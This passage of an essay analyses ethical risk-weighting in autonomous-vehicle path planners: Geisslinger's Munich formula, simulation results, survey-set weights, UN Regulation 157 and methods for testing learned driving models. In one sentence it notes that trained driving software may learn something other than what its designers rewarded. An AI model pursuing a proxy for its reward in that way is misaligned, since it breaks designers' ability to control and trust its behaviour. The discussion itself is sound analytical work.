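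- **Responsibility** reduces the weight of risks to people who caused the danger. Each person has a value r from 0 to just under 1.

The full formula is:

Risk cost = w_B B + w_E E + w_M M − (w_B / n)(r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ)

The w's are weights. Geisslinger calls the third term maximin, but unlike Leben's rule, it leaves out how likely the harm is. Suppose one path will certainly cause two people harms of 0.6 and 0.5, and another gives each of them a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 1. The third term favours the first path because its greatest harm is 0.6, compared with 1 on the second. If each harm number is the chance that the harm kills the person, Leben's rule favours the second path, because the worst-off person has a 0.5 chance of survival on it, compared with 0.4 on the first.

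The responsibility term is a mild version of a rights-based idea. The software calculates the area each road user could reach without breaking traffic rules. If a collision would happen outside that area, the person who left it bears responsibility. An r of 0.5 halves the weight of that person's risk in the total. Drivers of motor vehicles also get a small r even when they break no rule, because heavy vehicles make the road more dangerous. Geisslinger leaves the exact values open.

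The earlier paper by Geisslinger and colleagues printed this term without dividing it by n, a small error that could make the term dangerous. With five people involved and an r of 0.5, a responsible person's risk would then count as 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 times its value, so the car could lower its cost by endangering that person. The dissertation discusses this danger and prevents it by dividing the term by n.

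### The cap on acceptable risk

The planner's second step applies a maximum acceptable risk. If any paths fall below it, the car must choose one of them. Otherwise, the car considers every remaining path that is physically possible and compares them by risk cost alone, ignoring delay and comfort.

Geisslinger tested the cap on a simulated country road, with a slow scooter ahead of the car and trucks approaching in the opposite lane. Without a cap, the car overtook because the penalty for driving slowly outweighed the risk. With a cap of one in ten million, it stayed behind the scooter. The cap therefore limits the problem Leben concedes, although the car's goals can still outweigh risks below the cap.

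The risk cap looks like the filter in a rights-based rule, but it stops applying when every path exceeds it, which is likely in a dilemma. The cap can keep a car out of dangerous situations, but once the car is in one, the cap doesn't protect any particular person, and the weights determine who bears the risk.

### A choice that depends on the weights

Suppose a cyclist has swerved into a car's lane just ahead of it, and a truck is approaching in the other lane. The car can brake in its lane or steer left. We can ignore the truck driver, who is well protected, and set γ to 1 and every r to 0.

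| Path | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Average (B) | Difference (E) | Greatest harm (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 50% × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| Steer left | 20% × 0.5 = 0.10 | 20% × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.8 |

With equal weights of one-third, braking scores 0.35 and steering left scores 0.33. The car chooses the lower score, so it steers left. Geisslinger's dissertation uses weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off term. With these weights, braking scores 0.326 and steering left scores 0.356, so the car brakes.

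Those weights give the most importance to total risk, yet with them the planner selects the path with both the higher total risk and the higher risk for the worst-off person. That path fails both the utilitarian rule and Leben's version of maximin. The planner selects it because the greatest harm isn't multiplied by its probability, which makes that term much larger than the others. Setting γ at 10 would shrink the term enough to make the car steer left again.

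### Who was harmed in the simulations

Geisslinger ran six versions of the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic situations. Some came from recorded traffic, and researchers had designed others to be dangerous. CommonRoad scenarios are hard to solve. The winning planners in the two phases of a 2023 competition completed only 36 and 50 per cent of the scenarios set. The table shows the total harm score from all collisions, where 1 is equivalent to one certain serious injury. The column for other road users also includes pedestrians and cyclists.

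| What the planner minimises | Own car | Other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality of risk | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest possible harm | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Mixture with the dissertation's weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Own car's risk | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk cost | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

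Compared with the selfish planner, the mixture reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half, from 3.41 to 1.50. Harm to the car's own occupants rose by 0.51 and harm to people in other vehicles rose from 3.16 to 4.23, but total harm fell slightly. The figures for other vehicles come from subtracting harm to pedestrians and cyclists from harm to all other road users.

The mixture reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by only 0.08 more than minimising total risk alone did, and it increased total harm by 0.31. Most of the protection for pedestrians came from simply including their risk in the total, since they are easily hurt and so contribute a lot to it.

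Minimising the greatest possible harm did almost as badly as having no risk cost. This result counts against the Munich version of maximin but has little bearing on Leben's, which takes probability into account. The Munich version can make a car accept a likely collision to avoid a terrible but very unlikely one that would be only slightly worse.

Adding a cap of one in 100,000 reduced the mixture's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. A stricter cap of one in a million reduced it less, to 12.73. Geisslinger suggests the stricter cap did worse because the other vehicles in the simulation followed fixed paths and would run into a car that slowed down. The simulations left out the responsibility term for the same reason. The differences between the better planners are small and come from few collisions, so they could easily change with other scenarios.

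Speed is another obstacle. On one core of a laptop processor, the prototype took about 2.7 milliseconds to plan and assess each path. A hundred paths would take 270 milliseconds, and predicting the movements of five road users would add about another 100, but the planner is supposed to start again every 100 milliseconds. Faster code and parallel processing could probably fix this. Estimating the risks took nearly all the added computing time, while the ethical terms took only about 0.1 per cent.

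### What mixing principles achieves

Geisslinger defends combining the principles by showing that each can give strange results on its own. Under the equality principle, for instance, the certainty of maximum harm to two people is better than a 10 per cent chance of slight harm to one of them, because the first option treats them equally. Adding the other terms prevents this result.

But a mixture of rules can have the same faults as the rules in it. Suppose a cyclist faces a risk of 0.10 on either of two paths, while the passenger faces no risk on the first and 0.05 on the second. If the weights are equal and the greatest harm is the same on both paths, the planner chooses the second, which helps nobody, because it narrows the gap between the two people's risks. In general, the formula favours raising the safest person's risk whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on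 total risk. The dissertation's weights avoid this problem, as leximin always does, but the equal weights that Geisslinger and colleagues used in their earlier simulations do not.

According to the summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) argue in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the Munich approach takes some principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. People also balance conflicting principles, so the conflict is not a fault in itself. But the principles don't determine how much each should count, so people who disagree about which principle is right will disagree about the weights instead.

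### Who may set the weights

Geisslinger took the weights from an online survey. Participants answered nine questions, each offering two ways of dividing risk between two people. In one question, the first option gives one person an 80 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the other unharmed. The second gives one person a 70 per cent chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20 per cent chance of a harm of 1. Both options have a total risk of 0.48. Someone who cares most about equality will choose the second, and someone who wants to avoid the greatest harm will choose the first.

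The weights in the dissertation are averages over 247 people. For 81 per cent of them, some set of weights matched all nine answers, compared with about 7 per cent expected from random answers. This suggests that the three principles describe many people's choices fairly well. But the participants were mostly young men, Germany was heavily overrepresented, and views varied widely. Geisslinger acknowledges that an average is a compromise rather than a consensus, and suggests asking people in future whether they could accept a given set of weights.

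The survey also left out the weight that balances risk against speed, which Geisslinger set by experiment. This weight affects driving on every journey, such as how closely the car passes a cyclist, while the weights that balance one person's risk against another's matter mainly when somebody has to bear a risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues suggest that different countries, cultures or even individuals might choose different weights. If individuals chose, they would again have an incentive to protect themselves, and EU law already prohibits putting occupants first. A public authority seems a better choice to set the weights. It would also have to fix the harm model and γ, because a manufacturer could otherwise reverse the car's decisions without changing the weights.

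### Planners from 2025 and 2026

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) tries to correct a flaw in the Munich planner, which does not account for what other people can predict. For example, a car overtaking through another driver's blind spot might calculate that the manoeuvre is safe, although the other driver doesn't know it is there. The car in the paper therefore estimates how uncertain each road user is about what it will do next. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and waited for a larger gap when they could not.

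In the earlier comparison, counting everyone's risk made other road users safer and the car itself slightly less safe. It also slowed the car only slightly. At junctions, the car covered on average about 1 per cent less distance than one that minimised only its own risk. However, the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models for estimating it are still at an early stage.

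*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes judging each path by the reasons of the people it affects. Those people include policymakers and wider society as well as road users, and they may give different priority to safety, legality and efficiency. A planner that followed this proposal would need weights for many more considerations than the Munich planner has.

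*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) applies the Munich principles to reinforcement learning. Its "ethical" cost combines average risk, inequality and the most severe harm, while its "selfish" cost counts only the risk to the car. The term for the most severe harm ignores probability, as in the Munich version, so it may have the same weakness. Training adds another source of error, because software can learn something other than what its designers rewarded, as may have happened in the study by Mbrice and colleagues.

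### What deployed cars are known to do

No operator of driverless taxis appears to have published how heavily its planner weighs harm to different people. Waymo publishes crash rates and the injury models it uses to evaluate its cars, but these don't show how the cars choose between paths. Leben cites a 2016 Google patent for predicting what other vehicles will do and attaching a confidence level to each prediction, but a company's cars may not use the methods it patents.

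The cars' behaviour in reported crashes reveals little more, because all three rules could have produced the Waymo's braking in Santa Monica and the steering in Scottsdale.

More is public about what regulators require of simpler systems. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves but can ask a human to take over. According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, it allows such a car to swerve to avoid a collision only under three conditions:

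- Swerving is at least as safe as braking for the car's occupants and other road users.
- The car will not hit another vehicle or road user on its new path.
- No vehicle in the new lane has to brake unmanageably hard.

If a maneuver must leave the occupants and the other road users each at least as safe as braking would, this rule is close to a rights-based filter that defaults to braking and allows no added risk. In the base case, the car would have to brake, because swerving into the wall endangers its passenger. In Keeling's example of the head-on collision at a blind bend, the car could leave the road, since the passenger would probably die either way.

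Hölzer thinks braking should be the default for all automated cars in a crash. Swerving adds uncertainty, because other road users may react unpredictably, and a car that leaves the road may lose grip, roll over or hit something its sensors missed. This argument is strong when the estimates are poor and braking and swerving have similar expected benefits, but it is weaker when the difference is large, since a rule of always braking would apply even if a slight swerve would save several people at almost no risk to anyone else.

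### Learned driving models

Some companies, including Tesla and Wayve, use end-to-end driving models, which are neural networks that learn to turn camera images and other sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking. A fully end-to-end model may never calculate a separate survival probability for each person, in which case engineers have no payoff table to inspect and no weight in it to change. The model still has an implicit rule, in the sense that it will do something when every path endangers someone.

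That rule depends on the training data. Human drivers rarely face dilemmas and usually react by reflex, so a model that imitates them has few good examples to learn from. Leben also warns that machines trained on human judgements will pick up human biases, such as favouring people who seem familiar. Geisslinger considers requiring companies to disclose how their software handles ethical questions, but notes that this would not work for neural networks because people can't interpret them.

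The alternative is to test what the model does. Geisslinger proposes a library of simulated scenarios in which the ethical principles conflict. The 2,000 simulations are a starting point, because in some of them the best paths under different principles were more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. A tester could put the driving model in one of those scenarios and record which path it took.

Testers could change one feature of a scene at a time to help tell the three rules apart. In the base case, a utilitarian car brakes for one pedestrian and swerves for two. Under maximin, adding pedestrians makes no difference, but the car swerves if each pedestrian's chance of survival falls below the passenger's. A car that always keeps its lane swerves in neither case, and if the tester swaps the people in the two lanes, it hits whoever is now in front. To check for illegal discrimination, testers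 could replace a 20-year-old pedestrian with an 80-year-old and change nothing else.

The method from Geisslinger's survey could also estimate weights for the model. Each time the model chooses one path over another, that choice rules out every set of weights that would have favoured the other path. After many scenes, the remaining weights describe how the model behaves. If no weights fit all the choices, the model is either inconsistent or following some other rule.

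A model may behave differently on the road than in these simulator tests. Each software update could also change its implicit rule, so the tests would have to be repeated. Someone also has to decide which results are acceptable, and Geisslinger points out that current legislation doesn't specify how to test for compliance.

A manufacturer could make the rule easier to inspect by having the learned model propose several paths and a separate program score them with an explicit cost function. That would restore the payoff table, but the car could still take only a path that the learned model proposed.
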